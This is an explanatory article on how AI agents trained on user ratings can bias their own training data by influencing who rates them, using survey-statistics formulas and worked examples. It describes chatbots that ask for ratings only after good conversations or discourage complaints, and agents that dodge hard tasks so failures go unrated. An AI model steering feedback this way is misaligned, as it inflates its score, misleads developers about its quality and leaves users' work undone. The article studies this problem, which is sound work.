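# AI agents that influence who rates them, when and whether, and the bias this puts into training

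## How ratings are turned into training

Developers train chatbots and coding assistants partly on what people think of their output, but people rate only a small share of it. If a system's behaviour affects who responds, when they respond, or whether a response reaches the training data, its score can rise while its work stays the same or gets worse. This source of bias is called policy-dependent missingness.

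Survey researchers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem called nonresponse bias, which is the gap between the average among people who respond and the average among everyone. A questionnaire stays fixed while people answer it or throw it away, but each round of training changes an AI system in whatever way raised its score, and these changes may lead to a more favourable set of respondents.

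Feedback here means any human reaction that a developer uses to score an AI system, such as a rating, a comparison, a click, a reply, or an edit that the user keeps. The learning signal is the set of scores used in training after the developer has collected, filtered and modelled the feedback.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Engineers can write a reward for winning at chess, but it is hard to write one for giving a helpful answer to a question about a divorce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the goal from people instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two groups who in 2011 independently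 proposed inferring a program's objective from comparisons between behaviours.

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI builds ChatGPT by taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text, fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by people or other models, and then applying reinforcement learning.

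The standard procedure has four steps. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt. A person compares or rates them. The developer uses many such judgements to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the score a response would get. Finally, the first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation program adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard name for the model in training, used in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the policy. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do in each situation.

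Developers often fit the reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the formula turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CharacterFlywheel* for the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

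The reward model is fitted only to rated responses, but it can then score any response. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a developer can collect ratings on some episodes and still use the unrated ones to refine the policy. But missing ratings then leave no visible gap in the learning signal, because the reward model fills them in by extrapolating from the people who did respond.

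### Reward, baseline and advantage

The AI code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the model's training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion when p is above 25% and shows nothing otherwise.

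Training usually compares each reward with a reference value called the baseline. In the simplest version, which Lambert teaches, the baseline is the average reward in the current batch, and an action's advantage is its reward minus that baseline. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With Cursor's illustrative rewards, a batch of four cases might contain one accepted suggestion, two rejected ones, and one case where the model showed nothing. The baseline is (0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.0625. The accepted suggestion has an advantage of 0.6875, each rejected one has −0.3125, and showing nothing has −0.0625. If the programmer had rejected the first suggestion as well, the baseline would drop to −0.1875, and showing nothing would have an advantage of +0.1875, the only positive one in the batch. Training would then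 reinforce showing nothing, although nobody reacted to it. An action that draws no reaction has no naturally neutral score. The developer assigns it one, and the effect of that score depends on the other rewards in the batch.

### Feedback from live users

Paid raters judge what a developer gives them, while users of a finished product react when they feel like it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines explicit feedback as what a person gives consciously and a reward model can use directly. Implicit feedback has to be interpreted first. Thumbs ratings, emoji and written complaints are explicit, while continuing a conversation, leaving it or keeping an edit is implicit. Nie and colleagues tried both kinds at Meta, recording thumbs, "love" reactions and written comments, as well as whether the user continued the conversation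 within ten minutes.

Users rarely give explicit feedback, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Meta has found that only about 0.1% of messages get a Love reaction. Giving explicit feedback also interrupts the conversation, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026).

Implicit signals are plentiful but harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers over 1,336 multi-turn questions, and these signals raised their reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, paid workers who agree to a webcam are an unusual set of users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on the user's next message instead, since a correction or complaint often reveals that the previous response failed. The method improved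 performance on standard benchmarks without ratings or a reward model. Implicit feedback mostly lacks a clear negative signal, since a user who closes the window may have either given up or found the answer.

Cursor trains Tab on the suggestions its users accept and reject. The service handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), describes a similar process for Composer, the company's coding agent, which is updated as often as every five hours. Ye, Dong and colleagues therefore overstate the case in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (March 2026) when they write that the prevailing approach relies on human annotations and simulated environments and leaves experience from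 deployment "entirely unexploited".

Companies update the large chat products less often. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, while predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped to pick which candidate responses went into the fine-tuning data. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. The April 2025 update, which it rolled back within days, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

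Company policies permit more than these technical accounts describe. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version) says that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announces a similar rule, starting April 24, for individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot. The data GitHub may train on includes thumbs ratings and the suggestions that a user accepted or modified. Permission to train on such data does not show whether a company uses ratings as rewards, as a filter, or not at all.

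There is a technical reason to update models quickly. Tab's training method gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the policy only if the data come from that same policy, and after one update the old data no longer meet that condition. Meta saw the practical effect when it trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions. In a live test, the first model scored 10.6% higher on the company's measure of how deeply users engage. Reward models also become less accurate on newer conversations. One that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 61% of the preferences in that month's batch of interactive chats, but only 50% to 51% in the October, November and December batches, which is no better than chance.

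Each update changes the system that collects the next batch of ratings. The new version shows users different things, gives them different opportunities to react, and keeps some users while losing others.

A developer that keeps user reactions out of the reward can still use them to choose which model to release. GitHub trains its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit against an AI grader, but it chooses between candidate models partly by how often real users accept or hide the suggestions. The November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions in total (0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955). The same calculation for Cursor's new Tab model, which showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, gives a rise of about 1%. In both products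 the model controls how many suggestions it shows, so its acceptance rate can rise even if users don't accept more suggestions. The changes may still be worthwhile, since both companies wanted fewer distracting suggestions.

### Where selection enters

Selection here means that the feedback in the training data differs from what it would be if everyone had given feedback on everything. It can enter before people react, while they react, or afterwards.

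Many people never get the chance to respond. GitHub's rule excludes Copilot's business and enterprise customers and individuals who opt out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the company's commercial products, the owner of a team account can switch off the thumbs buttons for all its members. Opting out can also skew the sample. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks a thumb, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around that click. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't train on conversations from its commercial products by default, but makes an exception for those a user rates. The developer therefore receives only rated conversations from these users, with no unrated ones for comparison. Former users are missing entirely. Meta's measure of engagement depth, for instance, averages only over people who used the product during the test week.

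A person also needs an opportunity to react. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot scored each possible suggestion with a small statistical model and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%, so users had no chance to reject those suggestions. In chat, Meta asked some of its annotators for a judgement after every turn, whereas ordinary users decide when to give feedback, if they give any. Longer tasks will make these opportunities even rarer. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of proposing an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns, and then to receive a single judgement on the finished result.

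After users react, Meta filters the conversations because it cannot train on all of its traffic. Its pipeline removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, prunes near-duplicates, reserves at least 10% of the sample for opening turns and limits any one character to 3%. These rules are deliberate and known, so they are easier to correct for than a user's silence, but they can still go wrong. When the team selected difficult prompts by their low average reward, it got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model systematically scored long exchanges lower.

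### Selection and measurement error

Selection concerns which ratings arrive. Measurement error concerns what a rating says compared with what the person experienced. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot and 60 of them are satisfied. Ten leave a rating. Eight of the ten are satisfied, but nine press thumbs-up, because one unhappy person is being polite. Recorded approval is 90%, while true satisfaction is 60%. Politeness accounts for 10 points of the gap and selection for the other 20. In general, if Y is the experience, M is the mark a person gives, and R = 1 when that mark reaches the data, the total error splits exactly into two parts:

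E[M | R = 1] − E[Y] = (E[M | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 1]) + (E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y])

The first bracket is measurement error among the people who responded. The second is selection.

Collecting more ratings can average out random disagreement between annotators, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of response pairs, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on every label, including contradictory ones. Tested on unanimous pairs, the two models were right 70.9% and 70.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. Random disagreement had largely averaged out, though the team warns that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement. With selection bias, a million more ratings from the same kind of respondent only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Some measurement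 error also persists. Meta's models of user signals, for example, gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the response they were supposed to judge.

Recording rules can turn missing ratings into false negative ones. An open-source example, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, trains a code-completion model on whether the user presses Tab. If ten seconds pass without a press, the software records a rejection, even if the programmer has stepped away. Meta's thumbs-up predictor learns from a similar rule, which records a 1 for a thumbs-up and a 0 otherwise, so a contented user who never clicks counts the same as an annoyed one. It predicts the response propensity, the chance that an interaction receives any feedback, multiplied by the chance that the feedback is a thumbs-up. If 1% of users react and 80% of them approve, the result is 0.8%.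 If 2% react and the same share approve, it doubles to 1.6%. An analyst who looks for missing ratings in such a dataset will find none, because each one has been recorded as a rejection or a 0.

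## How missing ratings bias an average

### The covariance formula

Suppose that everyone who rates a conversation does so honestly, so that any error comes from selection. Let Y be the rating that a conversation would receive if its user gave one, and let p be its response propensity. A conversation with a propensity of 6% adds 0.06 ratings to the data on average, while one with a propensity of 2% adds 0.02. The average among respondents is therefore close to a weighted average in which each conversation counts in proportion to its propensity:

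average among respondents ≈ E[pY] / E[p]

Here E means the average over all conversations, rated or not. Subtracting the true average, E[Y], gives the nonresponse bias:

bias ≈ E[pY] / E[p] − E[Y] = (E[pY] − E[p]E[Y]) / E[p] = Cov(p, Y) / E[p]

The numerator is the covariance of p and Y. It is positive if better conversations are more likely to get a rating, negative if worse ones are, and zero if p and Y have no linear relationship. The statistician Jelke Bethlehem published this formula in 1988. The formula is approximate because the number of ratings varies by chance, and it becomes more accurate as ratings accumulate.

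Consider an invented chatbot that has 1,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 700 of them. Satisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 6% of the time. The developer can expect 14 good ratings and 18 bad ones, which puts satisfaction at 14/32, or 43.75%. The true figure is 70%, so the gap is 26.25 percentage points. To check this against the formula, let Y be 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one:

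E[p] = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.032

E[pY] = 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014

Cov(p, Y) = 0.014 − 0.032 × 0.7 = −0.0084

bias = −0.0084 / 0.032 = −0.2625

Survey researchers also write the bias as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. In the example, 968 conversations have no rating, and 686 of those (70.9%) satisfied the user. The difference between 43.75% and 70.9%, multiplied by 0.968, is again 26.25 points. Koch and Blohm (2016) explain in *Nonresponse Bias* that this formula divides people into fixed groups of respondents and nonrespondents. The covariance formula instead gives each person a chance of responding, which can change with the length of the questionnaire, the reward on offer or the interviewer's behaviour. It suits a chatbot better because a user who ignores the thumbs buttons today may click one tomorrow.

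With a yes-or-no rating, the bias depends only on the true share of satisfied users and the ratio between the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. In the example, the true odds of satisfaction are 7 to 3. Satisfied users are a third as likely to respond as dissatisfied users, so the recorded odds are a third as high, at 7 to 9.

Koch and Blohm describe two ways a covariance can arise. What a survey measures may affect who responds, as when people who read poorly don't fill in a written questionnaire about literacy. Or a third factor may affect both, as when people interested in politics vote differently from others and are also more likely to answer an election survey. Both can happen with a chatbot. A user may click thumbs-down because they are annoyed, or a difficult task may lead to a worse answer and also leave the user with less time to rate it.

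### Three kinds of missing data

Whether a developer can repair the bias depends on why the ratings are missing. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing, and statisticians now use three categories that grew out of that work. As before, R = 1 if a rating reaches the data, and X is everything the developer has recorded about the conversation.

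Ratings are missing completely at random if every conversation has the same chance of having its rating recorded, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y) is a constant. For example, if every user rates every conversation but a faulty server loses a random 90% of the ratings, the average of the remaining 10% is noisier but still unbiased.

Ratings are missing at random if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on what the developer has recorded, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Despite the name, ratings missing at random can still bias a simple average. Suppose that half of a chatbot's conversations are about programming and half are casual, and that it satisfies 80% of the programmers and 60% of the casual users, or 70% overall. Programmers rate 1% of their conversations and casual users 5%, whether or not they are satisfied. Out of 1,000 conversations, the developer can expect 5 ratings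 from programmers, 4 of them good, and 25 from casual users, 15 of them good. The simple average is 19/30, or 63.3%. But the average within each group is right, so the developer can recover 70% by weighting the two averages equally. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of being recorded also gives 70%.

Ratings are missing not at random if the chance of a rating still depends on Y after accounting for everything recorded. This holds in the 1,000-conversation example if the developer recorded nothing that explains why dissatisfied users rate more often. *Estimating response probabilities*, published by Statistics Canada, uses the term "non-ignorable nonresponse" for cases where the variable of interest is a cause of the response. The developer can't detect the problem from the data. If the chatbot satisfied only 43.75% of its users and every user had a 3.2% chance of rating,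 the developer would expect the same 14 good and 18 bad ratings. Without further assumptions, the worst-case bounds on true satisfaction are 1.4%, if every silent user was dissatisfied, and 98.2%, if every silent user was satisfied.

Whether ratings are missing at random also depends on what the developer records. If experienced users are harder to please and rate less often, their ratings are missing at random when the developer logs experience, and may be missing not at random when it doesn't.

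The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) reports that women were more likely than men to respond to the 2005 National Household Education Survey in the United States, and that weighting by sex resolved the problem. The usual weights could not remove the bias in the book's other example, the American Time Use Survey, because people who do volunteer work are more willing to answer surveys, even within demographic groups. As response rates declined over the years, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. This may explain why surveys did not show volunteering falling while other measures of community life fell.

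### Why a huge sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why extra ratings don't cure selection bias, using an identity that splits the error of an average into three factors. Let f be the share of the population whose answers reach the data, σ the standard deviation of Y across the whole population, and ρ the correlation between Y and R:

average among respondents − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

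The error equals Cov(R, Y) / f, which is the covariance formula with the actual outcome R in place of the propensity p. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 with frequency f is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives the middle factor, √((1 − f)/f). Because R records what actually happened, the identity is exact and needs no assumption about how people came to respond, though it does assume that their answers are accurate.

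Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. In the 1,000-conversation example, f is 0.032, so the middle factor is exactly 5.5. With σ at 0.458, a correlation of only −0.104 produces the whole 26.25-point gap. If the chatbot had a million conversations with the same response rates, the developer would get about 32,000 ratings, but none of the three factors would change. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from 17 points to about half a point around the same wrong figure. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for cases like this, where more data can make an analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

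The identity also shows how many randomly chosen responses would be as accurate as the biased sample. This effective sample size is roughly

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

In the example of a million conversations, a developer with 32,000 voluntary ratings would estimate the share of satisfied users about as accurately, on average, as one who picked about three conversations at random and learned whether each user was satisfied.

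Much smaller correlations can also make an average inaccurate when the population is large. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large 2016 election survey. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. Random sampling keeps the size of the correlation near 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 230 million voters that is about 0.00007, so a correlation of 0.005 is about 76 times as large as random sampling would typically produce.

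*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found the same problem in a 2024 election survey. The survey had selected 60,000 people from a commercial panel to match the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but Trump supporters were still underrepresented. Its 4,035 respondents in California gave an estimate of Trump's vote share only as accurate as one from 13 random respondents, and its 85 in Vermont were equivalent to 12. Part of this error came from comparing all surveyed adults with actual voters, but a smaller bias remained among confirmed voters. Correcting the 2024 figures with the average correlation between responding and supporting Trump in 2016 cut the typical error in a state's Trump share from 13 percentage points to 5. This worked because the correlation had changed little in eight years, which a developer can't count on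 if each new version of its model changes who responds.

Analysts can rarely calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true average. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses that states and localities reported. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

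| Survey | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70%, while the CDC put it at 53% (Harvard, 2021). In April, the survey's estimates from 250,000 weekly responses were less accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people would have given. The 95% confidence intervals of the much smaller Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves, while those of the Facebook survey were so narrow that they had almost no chance of containing it. If the CDC's count were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's overestimate would still be between 14 and 20 points.

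Known demographic differences explain some of the gap. The Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau weighted by both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, the two characteristics they could take from Facebook's method, its error grew by just one point. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos invited people by post from a national list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none.

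The comparison doesn't isolate selection, because Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, which includes any false answers. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure, so a small sample doesn't guarantee quality. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in India. A Facebook survey there with about 25,000 responses a week overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, while a telephone survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14. The telephone survey started with a random sample, but nonresponse reduced its effective size to about nine.

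### Response rates as a guide to bias

The covariance formula divides by the mean propensity, so a higher response rate would reduce the bias if the covariance stayed the same. But whatever raises the response rate usually changes the covariance too. The table below varies the response rates in the 1,000-conversation example and keeps true satisfaction at 70%.

| Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Overall response rate | Recorded satisfaction |
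|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3.2% | 43.75% |
| 6% | 18% | 9.6% | 43.75% |
| 12% | 16% | 13.2% | 63.6% |
| 2% | 12% | 5.0% | 28.0% |

Tripling the response rates of both satisfied and dissatisfied users leaves the bias in the average unchanged, while adding ten percentage points to each rate removes most of it. Doubling the rate among dissatisfied users alone raises the overall response rate but makes the bias worse.

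In a 2006 meta-analysis, survey methodologist Robert Groves compared studies of nonresponse bias. According to Koch and Blohm's summary, much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey. The share of people who took part at all is the same for every question in a survey, so it can't explain why one question has a large bias and another has almost none. A higher response rate may still reduce bias on average.

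In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) examined 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias. They found very little correlation between a study's nonresponse rate and its bias, according to the National Research Council. This is good evidence against judging a survey by its response rate alone. It is weaker evidence about surveys of opinion, because researchers can measure this bias only if they know something about the people who didn't respond, and they usually know facts from records rather than opinions.

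A later meta-analysis, Cornesse and Bosnjak's *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?* (2018), came to a different conclusion. It combined results from 69 publications and found that surveys with higher response rates were more representative. It used two measures of representativeness. The R-indicator is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the estimated response propensities, so it equals 1 when everyone is equally likely to respond. The other measure is the median gap between a survey's percentages and those in a trusted source such as a census. Response rates explained about 8% of the variation in the R-indicator and 2% of the variation in the median gap. The result for the median gap is less certain. Cornesse and Bosnjak call it significant, but the coefficient is −2.05 with a standard error of 1.14, so it is less than two standard errors from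 zero.

The two meta-analyses can both be right because they measure different things. The R-indicator shows whether response varies with known characteristics, and the comparisons with trusted sources mostly involve demographics. A survey can match the population's mix of ages without matching its opinions. A 2009 meta-analysis by Peytcheva and Groves, which Koch and Blohm cite, found that demographic bias did not predict bias in the answers surveys set out to collect. Cornesse and Bosnjak warn that their results show association rather than cause, and that researchers may be less likely to publish evidence of an unrepresentative survey.

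The R-indicator is particularly misleading when response rates are very low. In the 1,000-conversation example, the propensities are 2% and 6%, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Even if the developer knew these propensities exactly, the R-indicator would be 0.96, well above the average of 0.84 in Cornesse and Bosnjak's collection, although recorded satisfaction is wrong by 26 points. The bias is large because it depends on how much propensities vary relative to their mean, and one group is three times as likely to respond as the other.

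Comparisons of surveys with lower and higher response rates give mixed results. The National Research Council describes a study in which Keeter and colleagues ran two versions of a Pew survey. The usual five-day version had a response rate of 25%, and a more persistent version reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. This suggests that people who responded only after more effort resembled the easier-to-reach respondents on most questions, but even the persistent version missed half of its sample, so both versions could share the same bias. In Belgium, a health survey with a response rate of 61.4% gave a 19% lower estimate of poor health than a census with a response rate of 96.5%.

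A very high response rate limits the bias that missing answers can cause. For a yes-or-no question, the bias can't exceed the nonresponse rate, so if a survey gets answers from 95% of its sample, nonresponse can shift the result by at most five percentage points. Chatbot ratings have far lower response rates. At a rate of 3.2%, the limit is 96.8 points. None of these surveys had rates that low, so their findings are a poor guide to how much a developer would gain by raising response from 1% to 2%.

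### When bias changes a ranking

Reinforcement learning needs to know which behaviours are better than others, and it can often do without the true level of satisfaction. Suppose that behaviours A and B have true average ratings Y_A and Y_B, with biases b_A and b_B. Then

recorded difference = (Y_A − Y_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the average ratings being compared have equal biases, the biases cancel and the ranking is correct, however large they are. Subtracting a baseline also removes a shared bias, but only if every behaviour shares it, including those that draw no reaction. For example, Cursor's Tab model receives a fixed reward of 0 when it shows no suggestion, so a bias in the rewards for suggestions would change how often it shows one.

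The vaccine surveys suggest that comparisons are often more accurate than levels. In the United States, Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's weekly estimate of uptake had a median error of 12.8 points, but its estimate of the week-to-week change had a median error of only 0.7 points. The survey was about as accurate as 10,000 random responses for the change, but only 15 for uptake itself. It also estimated the gap between women and men more accurately than overall uptake. Bradley and colleagues nevertheless warn that the survey substantially overestimated the growth in vaccination. Both findings can be true because small errors in the same direction add up. An error of 0.7 points a week would reach about 10 points over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied. A small bias could accumulate over repeated training updates in the same way.

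The size of the average bias does not determine whether a ranking is right. In March 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 16 points in the average state, and its ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's. On the measure Bradley and colleagues used, that means the survey put roughly two thirds of pairs of states in the same order as the CDC. By May its overestimates were at least as large, but the correlation had risen to 0.78, or about nine pairs in ten. Two states are ranked in the wrong order when their biases differ by more than their true values do, and in the opposite direction.

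Missing ratings can easily bias a chatbot's scores and still leave its behaviours ranked correctly. Suppose behaviour A, from the 1,000-conversation example, satisfies 70% of users and behaviour B satisfies 60%. If users rate both at the same rates, 2% when satisfied and 6% when not, B gets 12 good ratings and 24 bad ones over 1,000 conversations. Its recorded satisfaction is 33.3%, below A's 43.75%, so the ranking is correct even though both figures are far too low. When the two response rates are the same for both behaviours, the better behaviour always has the higher expected score.

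Now suppose that B's mistakes are harder to notice, so that many dissatisfied users discover them only after closing the conversation. If 2% of its dissatisfied users leave a rating, B can expect 12 good ratings and 8 bad ones. Its recorded satisfaction is then 60%, which is accurate, while A's is still 43.75%, so training would favour B. B ranks above A whenever the response rate among B's dissatisfied users is below about 3.9%, even though B satisfies no more users than before.

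## What changes when the rated agent affects the response rate

Behaviour B overtook A because B's mistakes happened to be harder to notice. Training can produce such differences systematically, because it reinforces whatever raises the recorded score.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, let the response propensity depend on the situation s, the action a, and the reward y, which may itself go unseen. With R = 1 again meaning that the rating reaches the data, the propensity is

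p(s, a, y) = P(R = 1 | s, a, y)

Missingness is policy-dependent if the response probability p changes with the agent's action a. Even if the function p stays the same throughout training, changes in the policy alter how often each action occurs, which shifts the average of p and the covariance of p with the ratings. An action can also lower the response rate later, for example by leading a user to give up on the product.

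*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) models missing feedback by letting response rates vary with a conversation's topic and with whether the user was satisfied, but not with what the agent did. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* comes closer to capturing the agent's influence because it gives each response its own probability of drawing a reaction. For example, users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even if they enjoyed it.

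Policy-dependent missingness can occur whether or not ratings are missing at random. If the probability of receiving a rating depends only on the recorded situation and an action the developer logs, the ratings are missing at random and the developer can in principle correct the average. Training without this correction still rewards the action.

### A worse chatbot with a better score

In the 1,000-conversation example, a chatbot that satisfies 700 users has a measured satisfaction of 43.75%. If the chatbot starts asking for a rating whenever a conversation has gone well, and this raises the response rate of satisfied users from 2% to 10%, the developer can expect 70 good ratings and the same 18 bad ones. Measured satisfaction rises to 70/88, or 79.5%, although no conversation has improved.

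A worse chatbot that satisfies only 600 users and asks for ratings in the same way gets 60 good ratings and 24 bad ones, so 71.4% of its ratings are good. That is almost 28 percentage points higher than the better chatbot that doesn't ask. It would still score higher if it satisfied only 319 of its 1,000 users.

When the better chatbot asks for ratings, its response rate rises from 3.2% to 8.8%, and its measured satisfaction goes from 26 points too low to 9.5 points too high. The estimate is closer to the truth, but comparing it with the estimate for a chatbot that doesn't ask is now misleading. Common checks on data quality would not reveal this problem.

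A chatbot can inflate its score by asking for ratings after conversations it judges to be good, even if its judgment is imperfect. Suppose 70% of its conversations are good, and users who aren't asked rate 2% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones. If the chatbot never asks, 43.75% of its ratings are positive. If it asks after 80% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones, and a request raises anyone's response rate to 10%, the positive share rises to 74.2%. Asking everyone also raises the share, to an accurate 70%, because all users then respond at the same rate.

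### What training does with an unrated case

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method so that the model learns not to produce bad suggestions, instead of relying on a separate filter to remove them. For each case in a batch, such a method changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here r is the reward, b is the baseline, r − b is the advantage, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely.

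An unrated case has no reward r. If the developer drops it, it adds nothing to the update. Giving it a reward equal to the baseline would have the same effect, because its advantage would be zero. Dividing the update by the number of rated cases changes its size but not its direction.

Let m(a) be the share of cases with action a that get a rating, and q(a) the average score of those that do. For a given situation, the expected update is

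Σ π(a) × m(a) × (q(a) − b) × ∇ log π(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. Each action has an effective advantage of m(a)(q(a) − b). An action that scores above the baseline gains from a higher response rate. One that scores below it gains from a lower response rate, and its penalty disappears if nobody responds.

With complete ratings, a fixed baseline has no effect on the average direction of training. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so an equal push on every action cancels out. When the developer drops unrated cases, the push is no longer equal, and the expected update becomes

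∇E[mq] − b∇E[m]

The second term pushes the response rate down when the baseline is positive and up when it is negative, whatever the quality of the work.

Suppose an agent solves a coding task 20% of the time, and the developer scores success as +1 and failure as −1, with a fixed baseline of 0. Attempting the task then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while dodging it in a way that leaves no rating counts as 0. Training therefore makes dodging more likely. Once the agent stops attempting the task, it also gets no more ratings that could help it learn to solve it. In general, training favors dodging when the chance of success is below (1 + b)/2, where b is the baseline. This threshold is 50% for a baseline of 0 and 70% for a baseline of 0.4.

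If the baseline is the average score of all rated cases, it can rise during training. Suppose an agent gets equal numbers of three kinds of task, which it solves 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. When it attempts them all, its recorded success rate is 56.7%. The hardest tasks are below that average, so training favours avoiding them. The recorded rate then rises to 75%, so the middle tasks are now below average too. Once the agent attempts only the easiest tasks, its recorded success rate is 90%, but the share of all tasks it solves has fallen from 56.7% to 30%. This can happen only if the agent can tell the tasks apart and has a way to avoid each kind.

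A slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* (2026) settled on a safe action of this sort. Its more productive tools could fail and earn negative rewards, while a tool that only reviewed the slides always succeeded. At one late checkpoint, the agent called the review tool on all 35 turns, made no slides, and received a total reward of 0.35. Dropping unrated cases creates a similar safe option, though no feedback was missing here because the environment scored these calls.

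### Three rules for silence

A developer can count unrated conversations as failures or as successes instead of dropping them. The table below applies each rule to four chatbots with 1,000 conversations each. The last chatbot discourages complaints, so 2% of its dissatisfied users leave a rating instead of 6%.

| Chatbot | Drop silence | Silence is failure | Silence is success |
|---|---|---|---|
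| Satisfies 700, doesn't ask | 43.75% | 1.4% | 98.2% |
| Satisfies 700, asks after good conversations | 79.5% | 7.0% | 98.2% |
| Satisfies 600, asks after good conversations | 71.4% | 6.0% | 97.6% |
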